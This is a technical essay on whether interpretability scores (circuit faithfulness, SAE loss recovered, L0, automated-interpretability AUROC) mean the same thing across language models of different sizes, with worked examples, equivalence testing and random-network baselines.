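An F1 above chance would show that similar components exist in both models, but not that a faithfulness of 0.85 means the same in both. The p-value rule has a more basic problem, because a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality. Suppose the average scores on two templates differ by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With ten prompts per template, p is about 0.15 and the method passes. With 100 prompts per template, the method fails by a wide margin on the same difference, so using fewer prompts makes a method more likely to pass.

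An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 0.05, and requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. In the example with ten prompts, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.22, so the method does not pass. With 1,000 prompts per template and a difference of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.009 to 0.031, so the method passes, even though Welch's test would find a significant difference (p = 0.003).

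The more detailed procedure, Mechanistic Validity's *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, scores a set of circuits under different conditions and checks whether their ranking stays the same. A rank correlation above 0.9 counts as strong invariance and makes comparisons between conditions valid. Between 0.7 and 0.9, invariance is partial, and only the order of the circuits is comparable. Below 0.7, the score is taken to mean different things in different conditions. A separate rule treats differential item functioning on more than 20% of items as substantial non-invariance.

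A rank correlation cannot detect a shift in intercept or a change of slope. Suppose five circuits score 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 in a small model, and equally faithful circuits all score 0.15 higher in a large one. The rank correlation is 1, yet a score of 0.65 in the large model represents the same faithfulness as 0.50 in the small one. The framework's definition of equal-intercept invariance rules out such a shift, so its threshold is weaker than its definition. A high correlation can also hide errors in close comparisons, as it did in the benchmarks that Zheng and Yang studied.

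A low correlation is also ambiguous. If random error makes up 20% of the variance of the scores in each condition, the correlation will be only about 0.8 even under perfect invariance. The true order of the circuits may also differ between models, because the most faithful circuit in one model may not have the most faithful counterpart in another.

The 20% rule counts biased items but ignores the size and direction of their bias. A strong bias towards the larger model on 10% of prompts can shift the average score substantially, while biases on 30% may cancel out. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found DIF between English and another language in an average of 48% of the questions in MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and 32% of those in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, both above the 20% limit.

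The framework describes procedures for comparing model sizes but reports no results from them. F07's example command varies tasks and prompts but not models. A companion test, Mechanistic Validity's *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, covers three sizes of GPT-2, but it measures the overlap between circuits and also has no reported results. The framework's case study of a well-known GPT-2 Small circuit still lists as untested whether other sizes of GPT-2 use the same structure.

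Mechanistic Validity acknowledges that a full invariance test would be a substantial undertaking and suggests comparing each model's gain over an untrained version of itself instead. Subtracting that baseline can correct for different starting points, but not for different slopes. Comparing levels of faithfulness also requires equal intercepts, although the framework says that equal loadings are enough for comparisons across models.

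### Noise in circuit scores

A circuit search uses a sample of prompts, and another sample may give a different circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates these effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

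They then repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets for each of three simple language tasks. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable.

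Results varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small, so error variances probably differ between models and strict invariance is unlikely to hold. The two models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show that size caused the difference.

A score can stay stable while the explanation it evaluates changes. Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings for the circuit search in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, on a task where the model must give a year later than a given one. With six of the settings, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of prompts. Yet the overlap between those six circuits and a median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

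Some of the noise comes from the formula for faithfulness, which divides the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. If a circuit's effect is 0.05 below the full model's, its faithfulness is 0.90 when the full model's effect is 0.50, but −4 when the full model's effect is 0.01. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that extremely poor scores on single prompts usually occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero. On one prompt in GPT-2 Small, a circuit with 31 connections scored within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They consider this variation largely harmless because the circuit's actual output stays close to the model's. When models are compared, however, the one with more near-zero effects will have noisier scores, even if its circuits are just as good.

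More prompts reduce the error. If a score has reliability ρ, using n times as many prompts raises it to

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 50 prompts give a reliability of 0.6 in one model and 0.8 in another, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the first model needs about 133 prompts to reach 0.8. The formula assumes that the added prompts resemble the old ones. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different sentence templates, so adding a template may change what the score measures.

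### A test on two families at three sizes

Suppose a researcher wants to compare Pythia at 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters with Qwen2.5 at 0.5, 3 and 14 billion. Each of the six models is a group, and the explanations are the respondents. The test could go as follows:

1. Choose 40 behaviours that all six models perform reliably, and find a circuit for each behaviour in each model, using the same prompts throughout.
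2. Damage each circuit in known steps by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its connections with random ones from elsewhere in the model. This gives 200 explanations per model.
3. Score every explanation in four ways, on prompts that the circuit search did not use. The scores could be the share of the logit difference the circuit keeps, how closely its probabilities match the full model's, how often it gives the same top answer, and how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated.
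4. For each model, estimate how steeply each score falls as the damage increases.
5. Fit the configural model to all six groups, then make the loadings equal, then the intercepts.

Damaged circuits add variation to the analysis, since the best circuits from a search may all score near the top of the scale. The researcher also has reason, independent of the scores, to expect a circuit that has lost half its connections to be worse than the original. A completely replaced circuit should have almost no faithfulness, so its score estimates the scale's starting point in each model.

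The slopes need careful interpretation because the same percentage of damage may harm one model more than another. Suppose the four scores fall by the following amounts when a circuit goes from intact to completely replaced.

| Score | Small model | Large model, case A | Large model, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference kept | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Match of probabilities | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
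| Same top answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Loss under ablation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In case A, every slope in the large model is half as steep. The scores may be half as sensitive there, or the original circuits may have been only half as faithful, so there was less faithfulness to lose. If complete replacement lowers the construct by an amount k, a score with loading λ has slope λk, and we cannot estimate λ and k separately from the data. But k cancels in the ratio between two slopes. In case B, the slope for the top answer changes from half the slope for the logit difference to equal to it, so at least one of the two loadings must have changed, whatever the value of k in each model.

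With four scores and six models, equal loadings add 15 constraints and equal intercepts add another 15. The researcher should first run the sequence of tests on the three sizes within each family. If the constraints hold within Pythia and within Qwen2.5 but not between them, the researcher can use the scores to compare sizes within each family but not to compare the two families. The researcher could then replace the groups with log size and test whether τ₁ and λ₁ differ from zero.

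The 200 explanations for a model are not independent, because five versions of each circuit share the same behaviour. Standard formulas, which assume independence, would overstate the evidence. One solution is to resample whole behaviours, keeping all the circuits for a behaviour together across damage levels and models.

Evidence suggests that slopes can differ greatly. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested scores that rate the faithfulness of written explanations. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that Rihanna is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other. Both copies should say that Rihanna is not a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. The researchers then counted how often each score favoured the faithful explanation. Random choice would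 favour it half the time.

One score replaces the explanation with dots and measures how much the model's answer changes. On the fact-checking task, the faithful explanation scored higher 82% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% of the time in Gemma-2-9B. The score's loading on faithfulness was therefore probably positive in Qwen and negative in Gemma, so equal scores from these two models would not indicate equal faithfulness.

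Zaman and Srivastava also compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no uniform trend. As model size increased, a score based on paraphrasing the explanation got better at identifying faithful explanations on two tasks and worse on another. These changes may not come from the scores themselves, however, because the false facts took hold more reliably in larger models and the two larger models were compressed versions.

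### Obstacles to a convincing test

A study of six models can show whether scores are comparable among those six, but it provides little evidence about large models in general, because each family contributes only three sizes and developers usually release one training run per size. A difference between the 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameter versions of Pythia could be due to chance in training. Checking this would require training each size several times from different random starting points.

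Adding existing models does not fully solve the problem, because they are not independent samples. Models in a family share training data and methods, and many public models are modified copies of others. Kearns adds that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes quickly. Zheng and Yang partly address the dependence by using models from one set of owners to choose questions and then ranking models from another set. Stewart and colleagues had only 32 models from the two developers, and decided against a full multi-group analysis because they could not establish that it would work for such small, related groups.

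Finally, researchers have no agreed anchor, since Shanklin and colleagues regard faithfulness as incompletely specified. As with survey items, agreement among most of the scores would not show which are unbiased, because the scores that agree may share a formula that favours large models. Deliberately damaging a circuit helps only partly, because the researcher knows how much of the circuit has changed but not how faithful it was originally.

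## What the formulas for recovery and sparsity imply

Some failures of invariance can be seen from a score's formula alone. The formula may contain quantities that depend on the model but not on the explanation. If those quantities change with model size, the score changes too, even for equally good explanations. Loss recovered and circuit faithfulness both have this problem. L0 has a related one because it counts active latents, and the same count is a tighter limit in a wider model.

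### Loss recovered

Loss recovered compares the language model's cross-entropy loss (CE) in three runs on the same text: unchanged, with one layer zeroed, and with the SAE's reconstruction in that layer's place. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, define loss recovered by a formula equivalent to this one:

loss recovered = (CE_zero − CE_SAE) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

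An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Call CE_SAE − CE_clean the added loss, which is the damage the SAE does, and call CE_zero − CE_clean the gap. The numerator is the gap minus the added loss, so

loss recovered = 1 − added loss / gap

The SAE affects the added loss but not the gap, which depends on the model, the layer and the text, and which researchers could measure before training any SAE. Within one layer of one model, the gap is the same for every SAE, so dividing by it preserves the ranking by added loss. Between models, dividing by the gap changes the unit. If the construct is how little loss an SAE adds, the score in the factor model has the same starting point everywhere, because an SAE that adds no loss always scores 100%. But its slope is 1/gap, so the loadings differ whenever two models have different gaps.

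Larger models usually have a lower clean loss, so the gap widens with size unless the zeroed loss falls at least as much. The figures below are invented. Losses are in nats (natural-log units), and the SAE adds 0.15 to each model's loss.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Zeroed loss | 11 | 12 |
| Gap | 7.5 | 10 |
| Loss with the SAE | 3.65 | 2.15 |
| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 98.5% |
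| Share of training compute left | 43% | 24% |

The large model has the better SAE by loss recovered, but the last row reverses the order. That row relies on the fact that a language model's loss falls predictably as training compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with the SAE inserted performs like one trained with a fraction (CE_clean / CE_SAE)^20 of the original compute. This fraction is (3.5 / 3.65)^20, or 43%, for the small model and (2.0 / 2.15)^20, or 24%, for the large model. The large model's fraction is smaller because, when loss is already low, reducing it by the same 0.15 requires increasing compute by a larger factor.

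Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found this contrast in a real model. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Its loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions inserted had the same loss as a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. (On the curve used above, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 12%.) They preferred the compute figure and reported the 98.2% in a footnote. They argued that zeroing the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every component reads and adds to, does so much damage that even an SAE that explains behaviour very poorly can recover a high percentage of the loss.

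Most papers give the ratio without the losses used to calculate it. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) also reports the clean and zeroed losses, so we can work out the added loss. The SAEs in this table all have 64 active latents and a dictionary eight times the model's width.

| Model and layer | Clean loss | Zeroed loss | Loss recovered | Added loss (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
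| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 3.44 | 8.93 | 93.8% | 0.34 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 3.44 | 12.73 | 94.7% | 0.49 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 2.96 | 11.96 | 94.6% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 12 | 2.29 | 15.98 | 98.3% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 2.29 | 23.30 | 93.6% | 1.34 |

The SAEs at layer 1 of Pythia-70M and layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B have almost the same loss recovered, but the one in Qwen adds four times as much loss. Loss recovered and added loss can rank SAEs in opposite orders even within a single model. In Pythia-70M, the layer 3 SAE scores higher on loss recovered than the layer 1 SAE but adds more loss.

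Zeroed losses this high are weak evidence of how much a layer matters. A model that gave equal probability to 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, would have a loss of 11.9. With layer 24 zeroed, Qwen2.5-3B has a far worse loss of 23.3 because it confidently predicts the wrong tokens. The baseline for loss recovered therefore depends partly on how confident the model's wrong predictions are after zeroing. The table does not isolate the effect of model size, because the layers are at different depths and every SAE was trained on 200,000 tokens regardless of model size.

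Mendoza-Smith proposes a compressed SAE in which each latent writes to only a few coordinates of the activation. With seven coordinates, it keeps 86% of the standard SAE's loss recovered at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 84% at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, which makes the effect of compression look about the same in both models. But compression adds 1.2 nats of loss in Pythia and 2.1 in Qwen.

### What the alternatives hold fixed

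Researchers can score a reconstruction in at least three other ways. In each, they compare a different quantity to decide whether two SAEs are equally good.

| Score | What equal scores mean | What can still shift it between models |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The same share of the damage from zeroing avoided | The zeroed loss |
| Added loss | The same rise in loss per token | The tokenizer and the clean loss |
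| Compute equivalent | The same share of training compute left | The curve relating loss to compute |
| Unexplained variance | The same share of the activations' variance missed | A few very large activations |

Added loss is the simplest fix, because it doesn't use the gap. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which presents more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses it as the main score. Added loss works best within a model family, because families split text into tokens differently. An added loss of 0.15 per token is 0.0375 per character if tokens average four characters, but 0.030 if they average five. Reporting added loss per character or byte would solve that, but it wouldn't settle whether 0.15 per token is small for a model whose loss is 3.5 and large for one whose loss is 2.0.

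Added loss also depends on where the SAE is placed. Lieberum and colleagues found that it was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the output of a single attention block or multi-layer perceptron, even though all of them left a similar share of the variance unexplained. They suggest that a single block supplies only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output has little effect on later layers. If so, added loss could also vary with the model's depth, because each block in a model with more layers may supply a smaller part of the stream, and the same relative error would then add less loss.

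The compute equivalent shows how much a loss increase of 0.15 matters, but calculating it requires a curve fitted to the losses of several models trained by the same recipe. OpenAI had those losses for the GPT-4 series, but outsiders rarely have them for a commercial model. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose that compute cannot push the loss below 1.5, and that the rest of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.15. The compute equivalents of the two models in the invented example are then 62% and 17%, compared with 43% and 24% under the simpler curve. The order must stay the same when both models lie on one curve of this kind, but the percentages are not precise measurements. If the models come from two families with different curves, even the order could change.

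Unexplained variance is computed from the activations alone, without the model's predictions. It is the SAE's average squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation. This division makes it insensitive to the overall size of the activations, which can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. A few extreme activations can still distort it. Suppose 90% of a model's activation variance comes from a handful of huge values that the SAE reproduces perfectly, and the SAE misses 20% of the remaining variance. Its unexplained variance is 2%. In a model without huge values, an SAE that misses 20% of the variance scores 20%.

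Such outliers occur in real models, and are more common in some than in others. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs from the team that develops the Qwen models, covers seven of those models. The outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token of a text, and the team filtered them out of the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores 44 released SAEs on both the usual unexplained variance and a "content" version meant to separate out the outliers' effect. For one Gemma-2-2B SAE, the two scores are 0.226 and 0.238, so the correction is small. The paper also notes that the Qwen team did not specify its filtering threshold, so outsiders cannot reproduce the same conditions exactly.

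A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the model still works. In Mendoza-Smith's tests on Pythia-70M, the compressed SAE had a relative error (the length of the error divided by the length of the activation) of 0.54 at layer 3 and 0.38 at layer 5. Yet loss recovered was 82% at layer 3 and −35% at layer 5, which means that the SAE at layer 5 raised the loss more than zeroing the layer did. Layer 5 is the model's last, so even small errors there directly affect the predictions.

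Recent work has not settled on one score. Loss recovered against a zeroed layer remains common. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for SAEs on Qwen3-8B. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports the loss with the SAE inserted and the variance explained. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports normalized error and variance explained for SAEs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. *Qwen-Scope* includes no reconstruction score in its account of SAE training. The training text also differs. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B used a public dataset, while the Gemma and Qwen sets used proprietary data.

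The Qwen3-8B results show that a small difference in loss recovered near the top of the scale can reflect a much larger relative difference in added loss. One SAE trained with a data budget of 5 million scored 0.984, and another of the same type, with almost the same L0 and a budget of 500 million, scored 0.989. Both SAEs belong to the same model, so the gap between clean and zeroed loss is the same for both, and the scores imply that the second SAE adds about a third less loss. Readers could make this comparison between models as well if papers reported the clean, zeroed and SAE losses next to the ratio.

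Karvonen and colleagues also tried scores that use labelled concepts, such as the professions of people in short biographies. These scores don't divide by a gap, but in a small model a low score may reflect the model rather than the SAE, because an SAE cannot isolate a concept that its model has barely learned. One type of SAE had a clear advantage on such a score in Gemma-2-2B and none in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having learned the concepts less well, and they ask whether SAE scores depend on model size.

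### Circuit faithfulness as a ratio

Circuit scores often have the same structure. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour survives. Let m measure the behaviour, for instance as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A common score is

faithfulness = m(circuit) / m(full model)

The denominator is again a property of the model. Suppose the circuits in two models both fall 0.5 short of their model's full logit difference. If the full difference is 2 in the small model and 5 in the large one, the circuits' faithfulness is 75% and 90%, respectively.

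The starting point can differ as well. With every component ablated, a model may still lean towards the right answer, perhaps because that answer is a more common word. If m is then 1 in a model whose full value is 4, a circuit with nothing in it scores 25%. Subtracting the empty circuit's value from both the numerator and the denominator fixes this:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

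Punzo and colleagues used a score of this form in their animacy study, with the output on the second prompt set as zero. Both ends of the scale are then the same in every model, but a given shortfall in output still lowers the score less in models with a wider output range.

If a large model's logits are twice as big as a small model's throughout, the ratio stays the same and the raw shortfall doubles, so the ratio gives the fairer comparison. But nobody knows in advance whether two models differ by a common multiple. The same problem affects circuit size when a search stops at a fixed threshold. At 85%, the search may stop 0.3 short in a model with a full difference of 2 and 0.75 short in a model with a full difference of 5, so the number of heads in the circuit also depends on the full difference.

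*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that the ratio also changes with how researchers carry out the ablation. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original study of the circuit had reported a faithfulness of 87%. It had replaced each component outside the circuit with its average over prompts containing three different names, and had treated a component as inside the circuit only at particular token positions.

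| Change in method | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Insert values from another prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Ignore token positions when defining the circuit | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the average | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Ablating connections and distinguishing between token positions, which most closely matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100%. Scores for two other published circuits were similarly sensitive to the ablation method.

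The last row of the table is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the circuit's logit differences on two prompts are 3 and 1, and the full model's are 4 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Miller and colleagues saw scores in the tens of thousands of percent on single prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher traced extremes of this kind to near-zero denominators.

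Miller and colleagues also listed the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. When two papers report faithfulness scores for different models, their methods may therefore differ too. Using one method for both models removes that difference, but the same ablation can still be a different test in each model.

Miller and colleagues' analysis of a tiny transformer built from a known program helps explain why. The transformer computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x, and one of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so a circuit has to include the connection to pass the test. Inserting the connection's value from another input changes nothing, so a circuit can leave it out and still be correct for that test. In trained models, the amount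 of information that stays constant across prompts probably varies between models, so zeroing would remove more necessary information from some than from others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that faithfulness scores can rank circuits in the wrong order, so even a test that was the same in every model would make scores easier to compare without making them correct.

### L0 and the width of the model

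Each latent in an SAE stands for one direction in the model's activations. If k latents are active, the reconstruction can vary along at most k directions, while the activation can vary along as many directions as the model's width. A fixed L0 is therefore a tighter limit in a wider model. *Qwen-Scope* sets L0 to 50 or 100 for models with widths from 2,048 to 5,120. Fifty is 2.4% of the smallest width and 1.0% of the largest, compared with 6.5% of GPT-2 Small's width of 768.

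If the variance of activations were spread evenly over all directions, any 50 fixed directions would capture 2.4% of it at a width of 2,048 and 1.0% at a width of 5,120. Real SAEs reconstruct far more than this because activations have structure and the SAE chooses new latents for every token. Measuring how much better they do requires knowing what an SAE would achieve on activations with no learned structure, such as those of a random network.

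At the other extreme, reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the width, because a set of that many independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly, whether or not the directions correspond to anything the model has learned. Gao and colleagues restrict their formula for reconstruction error to small values of k for this reason. They also found that as they raised k in GPT-2 Small, individual latents matched known features better and had more selective effects on the output, but both trends reversed at 512 active latents, two-thirds of the model's width.

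The point where this happens depends on the model. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with L0 values from 20 to 1,000. An L0 of 1,000 is more than the width of Pythia-160M (768) but less than half the width of Gemma-2-2B.

L0 also has to be interpreted alongside dictionary size. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could store a separate latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one with a single active latent, which would be as sparse as possible but explain nothing. With a larger finite dictionary, the same number of active latents can also carry more information. Specifying which 50 latents are active takes about 536 bits when the dictionary has 32,768 latents and about 602 bits when it has 81,920, the sizes that *Qwen-Scope* uses for its narrowest and widest models.

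Developers scale SAE dictionaries differently. *Qwen-Scope* gives most of its models a dictionary 16 times their width. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dictionary sizes and L0 targets, from 10 to 150, for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the dictionary is much larger relative to width in the smallest model than in the largest. Both designs are sensible, but a trend with model size in one would not be evidence of the same trend in the other.

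Some papers, including *From Isolation to Entanglement*, report sparsity as the percentage of latents that are inactive, which makes it depend more strongly on dictionary size. A sparsity of 99.8% means about 33 active latents in a dictionary of 16,384 and about 131 in one of 65,536.

The clearest evidence on model size comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed at 32, larger models needed a larger dictionary to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced the error more slowly. This could be because larger models contain more concepts, and Gao and colleagues expect very capable models to need many latents. It could also be because the larger models were presumably wider, which would have made 32 active latents a stricter limit for them. Both may be true. Repeating the experiment with k in proportion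 to width would help to separate the two explanations.

A larger dictionary cannot fully make up for a strict limit on k. In the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs, the error has a minimum that depends only on k, about 20% of the variance for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. If this minimum is higher for larger models, their SAEs will look worse at any fixed L0, and training the SAEs longer or making them bigger will not remove the difference.

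Dividing L0 by the width is one possible correction, with some theoretical support. Mendoza-Smith points out that the limits in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, are stated for fixed ratios of active latents to width and of width to dictionary size. By that rule, 64 active latents in Pythia-70M (width 512) would correspond to 256 in Qwen2.5-3B (width 2,048). Mendoza-Smith nevertheless used 64 in both models, choosing the number for reconstruction and interpretability. A fixed L0 would be the fairer condition if the number of concepts needed to describe a token depends mainly on the text, because a wider model should then not need more active latents.

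The formula cannot show which view is right, because the two views differ on what sparsity is supposed to measure. Researchers can avoid relying on either by training SAEs at several values of L0, as Karvonen and colleagues recommend for comparing types of SAE, and plotting error against L0 for each model. If two models differ both at equal L0 and at equal L0 divided by width, the difference does not depend on the choice of correction. If they differ in only one comparison, the difference may result from that choice.

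## Controls with random networks and shuffled data

A formula can show that a score depends on a model's width or loss, but not how large the effect is for real activations. Researchers can measure part of the effect by computing the score where there is nothing to find, for example on a network with random weights. The result is a null baseline, or floor, which estimates the intercept τ of the factor model. If the floor is higher in large models than in small ones, scores can rise with model size even if the explanations are no better.

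### Choosing a case with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI. Researchers apply a method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, then calculate

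p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

Comparing a trained model with randomized copies is a stricter test than comparing it with random guessing. *The Dead Salmons* applied this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations, on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 re-randomized copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, but much of it is already available from the tokens themselves.

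The choice of control determines what the floor means, because each one destroys some structure and keeps the rest.

| Control | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | The architecture and the text |
| Noise in place of tokens | The link between a token and its vector | The trained weights |
| Random SAE directions | What the SAE learned about directions | The trained model |
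| Shuffled pairs of inputs | The match between two models' activations | Each model's width and variance |

Some controls are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations, whose activations vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values across points destroys the smoothness, so every concept in the study passed a shuffling test easily. The study instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations as controls, and required a score above the 95th percentile of the control scores.

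### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured the floor at several model sizes. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a re-randomized model, with each weight matrix redrawn from a normal distribution that has the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
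- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens;
- the model at initialization, before any training;
- the trained model with noise inputs, where a fresh random vector replaces each token every time it occurs.

The main SAEs all had 32 active latents and a dictionary 64 times the model's width, and were trained on 100 million tokens of text. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to describe what activated each latent, based on passages where it was active. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked and had it predict from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect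 prediction.

At 6.9 billion parameters, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the model with noise inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider in smaller models such as Pythia-70M, where the random versions had relatively low scores, but Heap and colleagues describe the versions' curves as similar even at that size. Scores increased with model size for every version except the one with noise inputs.

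For comparisons between model sizes, the narrowing gap matters more than the overlap at any one size. Suppose the average scores were as follows (invented figures).

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Random weights | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The trained score is 0.12 higher for the large model, but the floor is 0.22 higher, so the part of the score that depends on training shrank. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the large model's latents are easier to interpret. A control that succeeds on a small model may also fail on a large one. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of score separated trained from random transformers well, but their transformers had only one layer.

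It is unclear why the floor rises. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as the SAE grows, which makes the judge's task easier. The dictionary grew with the models, from 32,768 latents at a width of 512 to 262,144 at a width of 4,096. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary could hold a separate latent for every token. However, their own checks weaken this explanation. Scores stayed stable when they varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 times the width of Pythia-160M, and when they shrank it to twice the width of Pythia-1B with only four active latents. The limit of 32 active latents was also tighter in the wider models, at 0.8% of a width of 4,096 compared with 6.3% of a width of 512. Heap and colleagues measured the variation between random seeds only for Pythia-70M, which also limits the evidence on size.

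The two kinds of random network gave different floors. On several measures, the re-randomized models were closer to the trained model than the model at initialization was, especially at larger sizes. Training changes the size of the weights, and only re-randomizing preserves that change. Mechanistic Validity suggests comparing each model with an untrained version of itself but leaves open which version to use, and the gain depends on that choice.

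Other common scores had similar problems. Explained variance was also closer between trained and random models than between either of them and the model with noise inputs. Loss recovered was uninformative for random models, because they predict so badly that their loss is very high with or without the SAE.

### Why random networks give interpretable latents

When a random network with fixed embeddings processes real text, every occurrence of "tasks" starts as the same vector, and the layers transform that vector in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "tasks" even though the model has learned nothing about the word. When the inputs are noise, the token has no consistent vector, so scores fall to chance.

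Heap and colleagues make this argument more precise with a toy model. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, so x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so the sparse structure survives. They also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not settle which effect explains the results on transformers.

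The latents of random models do differ from those of trained models in one measurable way. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the passages that activated it most and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rises in later layers, where latents are more likely to respond to many related words. In random models, it tends to be lower and does not rise in this way. One latent from layer 8 of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model was described as covering economic concepts and development, while latents from the random versions were active on single tokens such as "small", "tasks" and "Stark".

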